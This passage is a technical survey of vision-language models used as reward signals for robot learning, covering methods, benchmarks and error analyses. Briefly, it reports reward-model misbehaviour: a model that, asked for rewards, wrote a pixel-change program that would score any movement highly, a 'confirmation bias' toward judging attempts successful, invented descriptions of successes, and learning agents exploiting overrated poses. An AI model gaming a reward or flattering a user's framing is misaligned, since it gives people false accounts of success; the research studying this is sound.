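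Li and colleagues then converted LLaVA-1.5 into a CLIP-style encoder, which outputs one vector per image and one per caption, and compared the vectors by cosine similarity. The encoder passed 95% of the left-right pairs when the text accompanying the image included a question, and none without the question. A single vector per image was therefore enough, as long as the question could influence it. Kang and colleagues' impossibility argument doesn't cover this case because it assumes that an image has the same embedding whatever the goal.

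Less drastic changes to CLIP did not help much. When it was trained on LLaVA's data, with wrong captions made by swapping "left" and "right", it stayed at 1%. A version that used patch vectors and a much stronger text encoder reached 11%.

### Blind spots that remain

Many generative VLMs still take in images through a CLIP-type encoder, and the language model can't recover a detail that is missing from every patch vector. *Eyes Wide Shut?* found in early 2024 that even the leading models, including GPT-4V and Gemini, failed simple visual questions, and it attributed part of the problem to the image encoder.

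Newer models still depend on such encoders but adapt them. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that starts from the released weights of SigLIP 2 and is trained further on images of varying resolution. The language model also receives features from several of the encoder's layers, which may preserve detail that the last layer drops. But a small network merges each 2-by-2 block of visual features into one vector, which could lose some detail.

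Higher resolution helps with some details more than others. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, raising the input resolution of one SigLIP 2 encoder from 224 to 384 pixels improved the score for reading documents from 15.7 to 24.6. The score on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, rose only from 52.2 to 52.6.

Developers could switch to an encoder trained on images alone, but this makes training harder. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compared DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with an encoder already aligned with language. DINOv3 was excellent at purely visual tasks but learned slowly as part of the combined model.

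*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen et al., 2026) shows that VLMs often miss details that their internal vectors still contain, so the encoder is not always the cause of the error. A VLM can reason in words about a detail that has a familiar name, but it tends to invent an unreliable description for one that doesn't. It may therefore judge "kneeling" well but misjudge a peg that sits slightly crooked in its hole. Training on the specific task reduced the problem, which suggests that it comes from a learned shortcut.

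*MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) points out that generative training, like contrastive training, doesn't require a model to separate images that differ only in a small detail. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) finds that failures to recognise fine-grained categories have several causes acting together, including weak visual features and gaps in the model's knowledge of particular categories.

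### Choosing the better of two frames

Wang and colleagues' method, RL-VLM-F, requires only a sentence stating the goal and frames from the agent's own attempts. It works as follows for Meta-World's robot-arm tasks.

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores the frames.
2. Every 4,000 steps, the program picks 40 random pairs of stored frames.
3. The VLM describes both frames and how they differ with respect to the goal. In a second call, it reads this description and answers 0 if the first frame is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if it can't tell. The program discards the pairs marked −1.
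4. A small image network, the reward model, trains on the remaining answers.
5. The program recomputes the reward of every stored step, and the policy continues training on the new rewards.

If the reward model gives frames *A* and *B* the rewards *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*), it predicts that the VLM will prefer *B* with probability

$$P(B\succ A)=\frac{\exp r(B)}{\exp r(A)+\exp r(B)}$$

Training adjusts the rewards to make the VLM's actual answers more probable. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. A difference of 1 always gives a 73% probability that the VLM picks the frame with the higher reward, so the VLM never has to rate a frame in absolute terms.

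Wang and colleagues tested RL-VLM-F on pole balancing, three Meta-World tasks, and three tasks with cloth, rope and water. Agents trained on CLIP scores solved only the pole task. RL-VLM-F did better than the CLIP agents on all seven tasks, and on six it matched or beat agents trained on comparisons made with the true reward. The exception was cloth folding, where a usage quota limited the researchers to 500 comparisons.

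Moving the camera and making the robot invisible had made the Meta-World tasks easier to judge, but the CLIP agents had the same advantage. The goals were worded differently, however. For sweeping a cube into a hole, CLIP's prompt described the cube in the hole, while the VLM's goal was to minimise the distance between the cube and the hole. Only the VLM's wording mentions partial progress, which may account for some of the gain on that task.

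Comparisons also worked better than asking the same VLM to score each frame from 0 to 1. In the drawer-opening task, the reward model trained on these scores returned zero throughout, probably because nearly all the VLM's scores were zero. In a comparison, the VLM can still rank a drawer open by two centimetres above a closed one. This rewards the agent for partial progress, which a CLIP reward often fails to do.

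The VLM's answers were least reliable when the two frames showed similar progress, so small final adjustments, such as lining up a peg, are likely to produce the noisiest answers. In successful episodes, the learned reward had many small peaks but was still highest near the end in two of the three Meta-World tasks. The method can't judge the order of actions because each comparison uses two single frames.

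Because the VLM keeps comparing new frames, RL-VLM-F can correct some false positives. If the agent finds a wrong pose that the reward model overrates, later comparisons can lower that pose's reward. *FuRL* needed a true success signal to make this correction, whereas RL-VLM-F needs only a VLM that recognises the pose as wrong.

Comparisons do not add information by themselves. Ghosh and colleagues also train a reward model on pairwise preferences, but they get each preference by summing CLIP-style scores over two stretches of behaviour and choosing the one with the higher total, so the preferences contain no information that the scores lack.

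### Rating a frame or an episode

*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* introduces ERL-VLM, in which a VLM gives each attempt a rating such as "bad", "average" or "good". The researchers argue that a rating is more informative than a comparison, which only identifies the better of two attempts. The VLM again writes an analysis before giving its answer in a second step.

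In Meta-World, the VLM rates single frames. In ALFRED, a simulated home, it receives a series of frames and the names of the actions between them, such as "move ahead" or "pick up object". In one episode where the agent had to pick up a mug, the VLM rated the approach to the mug "average", then switched to "bad" when the agent turned away and picked up a bowl. Such ratings can reflect the order of actions, though some of that information comes from the action names rather than the images.

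A small reward model then learns to predict the ratings. Let *R* be its total reward for a stretch of behaviour, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let *b*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ₊₁ be the lower and upper boundaries of rating *i*. The predicted probability of that rating is

$$P(i)=\frac{\exp\big(-(R-b_i)(R-b_{i+1})\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(-(R-b_j)(R-b_{j+1})\big)}$$

The exponent is positive only when *R* lies between the two boundaries, so the matching rating gets the highest probability.

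Early in training, almost every rating is "bad", and a reward model can reduce its loss by predicting "bad" for everything. The researchers therefore include examples of every rating in each training batch. They also replace the usual loss, −log *P*, with 2(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability the reward model gives to the VLM's rating. If the reward model gives one of the VLM's ratings a probability of 1% and another 50%, the first counts 6.6 times as much as the second under the usual loss, but only about twice as much under the new one. A few wrong ratings therefore harm training less, and this change improved results the most.

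The VLM made many errors. The researchers had it rate successful Meta-World episodes repeatedly and checked its "good" and "bad" ratings against the true state of the task. The ratings were right 90% of the time for sweeping, 67% for soccer and 65% for opening a drawer. The same frame sometimes got different ratings, even with the VLM's randomness setting at zero. With only two levels to choose from, it sometimes rated a fully open drawer "bad".

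ERL-VLM outperformed every baseline on six of seven tasks or task groups. RL-VLM-F roughly matched it on opening a drawer but learned almost nothing in ALFRED. However, both methods had only 1,500 queries for 20 ALFRED tasks, or 75 per task, so the ALFRED result mainly shows that ratings work better when queries are limited. The ALFRED agents also started with three human demonstrations per task.

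In these experiments, the CLIP baseline and RoboCLIP, the video-based reward, both did better than Wang and colleagues had reported, although their success rates fluctuated during training. With half its original number of queries, RL-VLM-F reached its earlier results on two tasks but fell short on soccer. The advantage of generative VLMs over CLIP scores in Meta-World may therefore be smaller than the first paper suggested.

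### Estimating progress from shuffled frames

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called Generative Value Learning (GVL) to estimate progress, meaning how much of the task is complete at each moment of a video. GVL shuffles 30 frames from the video and puts them in one prompt with the task sentence. The VLM then gives each frame a completion percentage and can refer to the percentages it has already given.

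Shuffling the frames prevents the VLM from relying on their order. When the frames came in their original order, it tended to give steadily rising percentages whether or not the robot succeeded. The first frame is still marked as the start because many videos would also make sense in reverse.

Asking about one frame at a time did not work either. Ma and colleagues measured quality by value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the estimates and the true order of the frames. For *n* frames, where *d* is the difference between a frame's two ranks,

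$$\text{VOC}=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For example, four frames with estimates of 10%, 30%, 20% and 90% have a VOC of 0.8. On one set of robot videos, GVL averaged a VOC of 0.74 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, while asking about each frame separately gave −0.08.

GVL can still detect the order of a robot's actions even though it shuffles the frames. For "press the red button, then the blue one", the VLM might estimate that the task is 50% complete in the frame where the robot presses red and 100% complete in the frame where it presses blue. If the robot presses blue first, the estimates fall from 100% to 50% once the program puts the frames back in sequence. Repetitive motions, such as stirring or wiping, are harder because many of their frames look the same.

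GVL did much worse on longer and finer tasks. On 250 two-armed robot tasks, such as folding a dress or removing gears, the median VOC was only 0.12. Adding one solved example of the same task to the prompt raised it to 0.37. Adding an example requires no training, but the user has to supply the demonstration.

A low VOC can also indicate that an episode failed. Ma and colleagues counted simulated episodes with a VOC above 0.5 as successes, and 71% of those episodes had actually succeeded. When they asked the VLM directly whether the robot had succeeded, only 33% of the episodes it counted as successes were correct.

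They also used GVL to give more weight to the most useful moments in human demonstrations. Robots that imitated the weighted demonstrations did better on four of seven real tasks, the same on one, and worse on two, opening a drawer and removing gears. On those two, the overhead camera did not show progress clearly, and the VOC was only 0.09 and 0.19.

### The probability of "True"

GVL works poorly with open models, which may understand a video and still have trouble writing 30 sensible percentages in the right format. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, avoid this by not asking for a number. Their prompt contains the video up to time *t* and a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, and the model has to judge whether the statement is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that its next word is "True":

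$$r_t=\log P(\text{"True"}\mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{task})$$

The program repeats this for longer and longer portions of the video. If the probabilities are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.60, the rewards are −3.9, −2.3 and −0.5. To draw a progress curve, the program rescales the rewards so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, which here gives 0, 0.47 and 1. The rescaled curve can't be used as a reward during an episode because rescaling requires the whole video. It would also reach 1 in an episode whose probability never rose above 0.003, so episodes can be compared only by their original rewards.

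Chen and colleagues tested the method on Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot videos, and on their own ManiRewardBench, which covers 130 real tasks. The table gives the average VOC on successful episodes or, for Gemini on ManiRewardBench, the range across four robot set-ups.

| Model | GVL, Open X | TOPReward, Open X | GVL, ManiRewardBench | TOPReward, ManiRewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
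| Molmo2-8B | −0.019 | 0.525 | −0.003 | 0.619 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.218 | 0.874 | 0.316 | 0.942 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | – | 0.890 | – | 0.864 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.572 | 0.430 | 0.57–0.75 | 0.45–0.58 |

The open models improved greatly, which supports the idea that much of their difficulty came from having to write numbers. Gemini got worse, perhaps because its interface wraps every prompt in a chat format. Adding a chat format to Qwen3-VL-8B's prompts cut its average VOC on three of the robot set-ups from 0.945 to 0.500.

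A reward that simply rose with time would get a perfect VOC on these videos, even if it ignored the instruction. Chen and colleagues therefore also paired 150 successful videos with instructions from other tasks. The average reward fell from −1.68 with the right instruction to −5.04 with a wrong one, which corresponds to typical probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. This shows that the reward depends on the instruction. But an instruction from another task often involves different objects or actions, so this is an easier test than swapping the colours in "the red block on the blue block".

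An alternative version measured how probable the instruction was, given the video, and worked less well. Chen and colleagues suspect that an apple anywhere in the video makes the word "apple" more likely, even if the robot never peels it, which is much the same weakness that CLIP has.

To detect success, TOPReward combines the rise in the model's preference for "True" over "False" with a yes-or-no question about the full video. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a random successful episode outscored a random failed one 94% of the time, compared with 73% for GVL. Like GVL, TOPReward can weight demonstrations for imitation. With 50 demonstrations per task, weighted imitation did better than plain imitation on all six real tasks. For example, it succeeded at putting a doll in a box in 10 out of 10 trials, compared with 7 for plain imitation. With only ten trials per task, some of these differences could be chance.

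TOPReward gives credit for partial progress, and its model receives the frames in order. But Chen and colleagues warn that its estimates may be noisy for precise alignment, fine spatial relations and small objects, because the model may not distinguish the intermediate states. CLIP rewards are also weak in these areas. Chen and colleagues chose "True" as the answer word because its probability differed most between successful and failed episodes, so even this method used some labelled outcomes during its design.

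### Queries, delay and training

The four methods differ in how often they call the VLM and how soon the agent can get a reward.

| Method | Use of the VLM | When the reward is available | Model trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F | Up to 20,000 comparisons per Meta-World task, two calls each | At every step | Yes |
| ERL-VLM | Up to 10,000 ratings per Meta-World task, two calls each | At every step | Yes |
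| GVL | One prompt for 30 frames | After the episode | No |
| TOPReward | One pass for each portion of video scored | During the episode | No |

*Reward-Zero* gives a time of 2 seconds per captioning call. At that speed, 20,000 comparisons would take about 22 hours with calls made one after another, while captioning every frame of a 10-million-step run would take seven months. The comparisons take far less time because the small reward model can score the frames itself once it has learned from the VLM's answers.

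GVL and TOPReward have no such shortcut. If those 10 million steps were split into 100-step episodes, GVL would need 100,000 prompts with 30 images each. TOPReward would need a million passes to compute scores at ten points in each episode, although each pass is short because the model writes no text.

Only TOPReward and GVL, when GVL is given no examples, are strictly zero-shot. RL-VLM-F and ERL-VLM use the VLM as it is, but they train a reward model in the agent's environment. This training doesn't need human labels, though the reward model can add errors on frames the VLM never judged.

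The two zero-shot methods have had an easier test so far. Ma et al. and Chen et al. used the scores to select or weight recorded behaviour, and did not train an agent to raise them by trial and error. Their results therefore don't show how reliable the scores would be with an agent that seeks out false positives.

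## How far stronger generative models widen the range of tasks

By late 2026, a prompted generative VLM could usually tell a successful attempt from a failed one on robot tasks far too hard for a CLIP reward, such as building a tower of exactly five blocks. One research team used such a model's progress scores to train a real robot by trial and error. Accuracy still varies widely between robots and camera set-ups, and exact positions are still hard to judge. Even a better model can't recover what the camera did not record or the instruction left out.

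### Grading 2,831 robot videos

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately VLMs grade whole robot episodes. Each VLM receives a video and an instruction and outputs a score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met).

Most collections of robot videos show almost only successes, so the researchers created failures from them. They cut some videos short and changed only the instruction for others, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf and a complete failure at cleaning the pot. They also added real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people had graded robots' attempts.

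GPT-5 mini filtered the generated examples, and one person then checked every example in the test set. The resulting benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot. The measure is the mean absolute error between the model's score $\hat r_i$ and the correct score $r_i$:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat r_i-r_i|$$

If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The table shows eight of the 22 models tested.

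| Model | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

RoboReward 8B, which is Qwen3-VL 8B fine-tuned on about 45,000 scored examples, outperformed much larger general models. Most of its improvement came on videos with artificial failures, where the error fell from 0.894 to 0.660. On RoboArena, where the failures are natural, it fell only from 0.847 to 0.768. Some of the advantage may therefore come from learning how this procedure makes and grades failures. GPT-5 mini's second place also calls for caution, because the model helped select the examples and the human checker saw its reasoning.

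No model did well everywhere. GPT-5 had an error of 0.28 on one laboratory's videos and 1.37 on another's. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of all 22 models on one set, 0.40, but an error of 1.49 on a set about pushing objects without grasping them. Even RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot. Users therefore can't infer much from a low average error about how well a model will do with a particular robot and camera.

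Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm. The robot began with a policy that rarely succeeded and received one reward at the end of each attempt. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
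| A person | 75% | 90% |

The two models' errors differ by only about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, yet training with one model succeeded on the monkey task half the time, while training with the other almost never did.

### Learning from failures nobody has graded

Researchers can easily label progress in a successful video by letting it rise evenly from 0 to 1, but a failed attempt is harder to label because the robot may get halfway and then drop the object. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids grading failures by training a 4-billion-parameter VLM on comparisons between videos as well as progress labels. The model learns to rank a success above a failure at the same task, a video of the right task above one of a different task, and a normal video above one that partly runs backwards. The training set has over a million recordings from 21 types of robot.

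They measured how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, using Kendall's rank correlation:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}-\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A model trained only on progress labels scored 0.31 on videos of scenes absent from the training data, some of which also showed new types of robot. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64. Over the same three steps, the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos hardly changed, going from 0.93 to 0.95 and then 0.94. A model can therefore do very well on this correlation, which is close to the measure used to evaluate GVL and TOPReward, and still be poor at recognising failure.

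With Robometer's reward, a real robot's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% for the smaller RoboReward model. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the robot picked up the wrong object. But both models need a large collection of robot data, and they need retraining whenever a better base model appears.

### The bias towards success

Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, return to models with no robot training. They first show how asking such a model directly for rewards can fail. They gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, described it as "unfolding the shirt", and asked for a reward at each moment. The model wrote a short program that measured how much the pixels changed between frames and rescaled the results to between 0 and 1, so any large movement would have scored well.

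The researchers call this confirmation bias: the model tends to score a video as if the robot were carrying out the instruction. They attribute the bias to training on human feedback, which can make models less likely to contradict a user. One example can't establish that cause, and this prompt was also misleading because it described the robot as unfolding the shirt. But a reward model is always in a similar position, because it receives the goal along with a video that may show something else.

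This error produces false positives for a learning agent. A model that labels attempts as successes by default is wrong most often early in training, when nearly every attempt fails.

### Describe first, then assess

Memmel and colleagues' method, Describe and Assess, separates the instruction from the images as far as possible. It needs no training and works with any VLM that accepts a prompt.

1. The program takes a small number of evenly spaced frames, typically eight.
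2. The VLM receives the frames and the instruction and lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
3. In a new conversation, it receives the frames and the list, without the instruction. It describes the robot and the objects in each frame and must not guess what the robot is trying to do.
4. In a third conversation, it receives the instruction and the descriptions, without the frames. It writes down what the scene would look like if the task were complete, then gives each frame a percentage.
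5. The program fills in the scores between those frames by interpolation.

If *o* is the video and *l* the instruction, the rewards are

$$r=A\big(l,\;D(o,E(o,l))\big)$$

where *E* lists the objects, *D* describes the video and *A* assesses the description. For the shirt, the list should be the same whether the instruction says "fold" or "unfold", so the describing step has no hint about which to expect.

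The object list also prevents the description from leaving out the one object that matters, or calling it something the assessing step can't match to the instruction. In the researchers' tests, writing a success criterion helped by itself. Separating description from assessment without the object list made the results worse, and the full combination worked best.

The prompt for the last step forbids the VLM from accepting a similar object in place of the named one, and requires a score of 0% throughout if none of the required objects appears. It also allows the progress score to fall. In one failed attempt to turn on a light bulb, the robot touched the switch without flipping it and later touched the bulb. The score rose to 30% but ended at 0% because, according to the description, the bulb was still off.

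### Results on videos

The researchers built their own benchmark, D&A-Bench, from 54 videos of a two-armed robot, half of them failures. Its 14 tasks include spelling "MAP" with blocks, pouring half a cup of cola and unplugging only the white cable. Each task has ten differently worded instructions. The table gives Kendall's τ on this benchmark (higher is better) and the average error on RoboRewardBench (lower is better). Describe and Assess uses Gemini 3 Flash unless the table lists another model.

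| Method | τ, D&A-Bench | Error, RoboRewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.24 | 1.80 |
| GVL | 0.27 | 1.34 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Plain prompt | about 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Robometer | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Describe and Assess | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Describe and Assess, GPT-6 Astra | 0.79 | 0.63 |

If no scores are tied, a τ of 0.67 means the method orders about 84% of pairs correctly, compared with 78% for Robometer and 62–64% for TOPReward and GVL. But each task in the benchmark has at most two successes and two failures, which gives only 53 success–failure pairs for each set of wordings, so the lead over Robometer is about three pairs.

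With GPT-6 Astra, Describe and Assess also scored 0.714 on the videos that Liang and colleagues collected for testing, compared with 0.648 for Robometer. Memmel and colleagues therefore claim the best results on all three benchmarks. On RoboRewardBench, their method ties with GPT-5.5, which also reached 0.63 with a plain prompt and its highest reasoning setting.

A plain prompt did better than Describe and Assess on one measure, the correlation between estimated progress and time. On Liang and colleagues' videos, the correlation was 0.950 with the plain prompt and 0.885 with Describe and Assess. A model that assumes every attempt succeeds will do well on this measure, but the same assumption makes it bad at spotting failures.

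### Training real robots

Memmel and colleagues also used zero-shot scores to train an agent by trial and error, a harder test than selecting or weighting recorded behaviour.

A robot was instructed to "put the fruit in the bowl". Its starting policy kept picking up a toy ice cream cone instead of the banana and succeeded 10% of the time. With Describe and Assess as the reward, the success rate reached 100% in about 90 minutes. With TOPReward, it ended at 5%, because TOPReward also gave high rewards to attempts with the cone.

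This is good evidence that a real robot can learn from a zero-shot score, but the task was favourable. A banana and an ice cream cone are easy to tell apart and easy to name. The agent also started with a large pretrained policy, which stayed frozen. The learning algorithm adjusted the random input to this policy, so the robot mostly explored movements the policy was already likely to produce. An agent free to try anything would have more chances to find a strange position that the VLM scores too highly.

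The scores also helped robots learn from demonstrations of mixed quality. In one task, the robot had to nudge a particular book off a shelf, grasp it and put it on a table. Two-thirds of the demonstrations included detours such as pulling out other books. Training only on the highest-scoring parts of the demonstrations reduced the average time of a successful attempt from 28.5 to 18.8 seconds.

Time and cost limit this approach. Scoring one video with Gemini 3.1 Pro took 24 seconds and cost 3.5 cents on average. Scoring the kneeling humanoid's 100,000 training episodes one after another would take 27 days and cost about $3,500. Starting from a policy that already partly works is therefore almost necessary, because it greatly reduces the number of attempts.

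### Whether a better model gives a better reward

CLIP models improved unevenly as they grew, and some abilities, such as telling left from right, did not improve at all. Memmel and colleagues claim that generative models improve more generally. They ran Describe and Assess on 28 models from four families and plotted the rank correlation against the price per million tokens. Within each family, the more expensive models did better. GVL improved much more slowly with stronger models, and TOPReward got worse.

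Price is a crude stand-in for capability because it also reflects competition, release date and the cost of running the model. RoboRewardBench contains several exceptions, since GPT-5 mini beat GPT-5, which beat the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The results for individual Gemini models are easier to interpret. The table gives τ on Liang and colleagues' test videos, with reasoning set to medium or low.

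| Model | Plain prompt, medium | Describe and Assess, medium | Describe and Assess, low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.280 | 0.379 | 0.418 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.278 | 0.407 | 0.478 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.499 | 0.517 | 0.609 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 0.620 | 0.591 |

Describe and Assess improved every model's result by 0.02 to 0.13 at the same reasoning setting. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro with a plain prompt added 0.24, so most of the progress in this table came from stronger models. Changing only the reasoning setting changed the result by up to 0.09, which makes the smaller gains hard to interpret.

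How a program gets the score out of the model still matters a great deal. GVL makes the model judge shuffled frames, so its scores will improve little even if a newer model understands video better. TOPReward's decline is weaker evidence about understanding, because it may come largely from restrictions on how the method can use the models. TOPReward needs the probability of the word "True", which Gemini 3 does not make available, and commercial models wrap every prompt in a chat format that was already known to harm the method.

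Gemini 4 Argon had the highest τ on these videos, 0.734, but a plain prompt worked as well as Describe and Assess. Memmel and colleagues suspect that the model had trained on the videos, because Describe and Assess still helped it considerably on their own benchmark. If they are right, 0.734 overstates how well the model would judge a new robot.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar set-ups

In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) asked recent models a simpler question, whether the robot had succeeded. Chen scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing gives 50%. The general models saw four frames of each attempt. The open model JEV-27B-VL and RoboJev, a version of it fine-tuned on 52,598 robot episodes, saw ten frames, plus final views from other cameras where available.

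| Model | One robot, 268 attempts | Eight other set-ups, 459 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| JEV-27B-VL | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |

The fine-tuning helped on the robot that appeared in the training data and made no clear difference elsewhere. The general models weren't fine-tuned for either column, so their lower scores in the second probably mean those videos are harder to judge. Chen says views from the robot's wrist camera and long tasks such as stirring and folding are especially difficult.

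A reward model with 78% accuracy can still give most of its rewards to failures. Suppose a robot succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and the model correctly classifies 78% of successes and 78% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it would reward 78 successes and 198 failures, so only 28% of the rewards would go to successes. At 93% accuracy, the figure would be 60%.

### Wrong objects and invented events

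VLMs still often misjudge where things are. *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) has a VLM steer a robot arm directly and check its own progress as it goes. It isn't a reward model, but it depends on the same judgements. In separate tests of these judgements, with 80 questions each, GPT-6 Astra was right 76% of the time about whether a movement had made progress and 82.5% of the time about whether a step was complete.

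When a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, controlled the robot in simulation, its most common error was picking out the wrong object or location. Another common error was declaring a task finished too early, even though a separate checking step was instructed not to rely on the controlling step's claim of success. Replacing the model with the stronger GPT-6 Sol raised success on the standard tasks from 67% to 83%, so at least some of these errors become less common as models improve.

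Lee and colleagues looked more closely at three mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model Google DeepMind trained for robotics. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave 5 out of 5 when the robot was still holding the toy monkey above the towel.

They then asked the model to describe each video in detail. For the closed drawer, it described the fingers closing around the handle and pulling. For the monkey, it described the robot putting the toy down. This prompt did not mention the task, so hiding the instruction does not always prevent invented successes. The model may have filled in what usually happens when a gripper approaches a handle. In Describe and Assess, such an invention would reach the final step as a fact, because that step has no access to the frames.

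These three examples were selected, and they come from an older model. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its successor, ER 1.6, is significantly better at detecting success. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a further version that tracks its own progress on continuous video.

### Quantities that are hard to put into words

Describe and Assess is also limited, because its assessing step relies entirely on a written description. This is enough for "the bulb is off", but a peg described as "slightly to the left of the hole" may be two millimetres off or five, and a robot learning to insert it needs a higher reward for the smaller error. Memmel and colleagues list exact distances and precise spatial relations among their method's weaknesses. The descriptions do contain distances, such as a gripper "roughly 10 centimeters away" from the bulb, but these are visual estimates.

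Numbers visible in the scene are easier. In a task to measure out exactly 16 grams of coffee, the VLM read 14.8 grams from the scale's display and gave the attempt 92%. The reading was useful, but the score may be too generous when the task required an exact amount.

In a related objection, *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that VLM scores are not smooth or consistent from one moment to the next, so small errors can send a learning agent in the wrong direction. If a robot stands still and its estimated progress goes from 40% to 46% and back to 41%, a reward based on the change will be positive and then negative. The paper did not measure this for prompted generative models, which are not in its comparison. Describe and Assess partly avoids the problem by scoring a whole episode at once and interpolating, but it scores each episode separately, so the same position could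 still get 40% in one and 50% in the next.

They also warn that an agent may hover close to the target without ever finishing. This can happen even when every progress estimate is correct. Suppose the reward at each step is the progress so far and the episode ends when the task is done. An agent whose progress rises steadily to 100% over 50 steps collects about 25 points, while one that hovers at 90% for 100 steps collects 90.

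Xu and colleagues use a standard remedy, which adds only the change in progress φ to the true reward *r*:

$$r'=r+\gamma\,\varphi(s')-\varphi(s)$$

Here *s* and *s′* are the states before and after a step, and γ is the discount factor. Hovering now earns nothing extra, and the addition doesn't change which policy is best. But *r* has to come from a reliable test of success, because the false positives return if a VLM provides it.

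For tasks that need precision, they replace the VLM's progress score with one computed from measured positions. Their program tracks points on the gripper and objects in three dimensions, and a language model uses five demonstrations to write a formula for progress from those positions. A real arm learned to insert a peg into a tight hole in 20 minutes and then succeeded in all 20 trials. With only a success signal, it had not succeeded once after 20 minutes of training. As with the hand-written rules for stacking blocks, the precision comes from coordinates, but the user can no longer specify the reward with just a sentence.

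### What the camera did not record

Any model can fail to judge an episode when the images it receives leave out the evidence. Chen had one person label 200 videos from public robot collections, and in 65 of them that person could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. The target may be outside the picture, or the recording may stop too early. A program that passes only a few frames to the model can also leave out a brief event such as a spill. On the other 135 videos, GPT-6 Astra was right 93% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was right 94% of the time.

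A larger model can't resolve the 65 unclear videos, though another camera or a longer recording might. Without such footage, the safest answer is "unclear", which a reward model can't give if it has to return a number. A program could withhold the reward whenever the generative model answers "unclear", but some real successes would then go unrewarded.

### What a short instruction leaves out

Instructions also leave things out, as when "Put the cup to the left of the plate" doesn't specify whose left. Lee and colleagues tell their models to judge left and right from the robot's base whenever it is visible. In MotorMind, "the bowl to the right of the plate" means the right-hand side of the camera image. If the robot faces the camera, these two rules give opposite answers for the same picture. Neither is wrong, and the image doesn't show which one the user meant.

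The same goes for how precisely the robot must place an object and whether it must let go. Lee and colleagues had to write rules for both before they could grade videos consistently. Under their rules, a video can still score 4 out of 5 if the object is in the right place but the gripper is in the wrong state. A user who wants the robot to move on to its next task might call that a failure.

The humanoid experiments with CLIP had the same gap between the prompt and the rater's standard. The rater did not count hands that merely touched as crossed arms, but the prompt never said so. Even a perfect image encoder could have rewarded touching hands and still been consistent with the prompt.

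With a generative VLM, users can at least add such conditions, because the model can take in a long prompt and apply a rule such as "left means the robot's left". The success criterion in Describe and Assess also shows the user how the model has filled the gaps. For the light bulb, it stated that the bulb must be lit, with the cord plugged in and the switch on. But the model writes a new criterion for every episode and may not resolve an ambiguity the same way each time. To avoid this, a user could write the criterion once, check it and use it for every episode.

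Clarifying an ambiguous instruction would help to diagnose errors. If a model misjudges "the cup to the left of the plate", the user can state whose left is meant and score the same videos again. If the errors disappear, the wording of the instruction caused them. If they remain even though a person can see the answer in the frames, the cause is the model or the way the program extracts its score.
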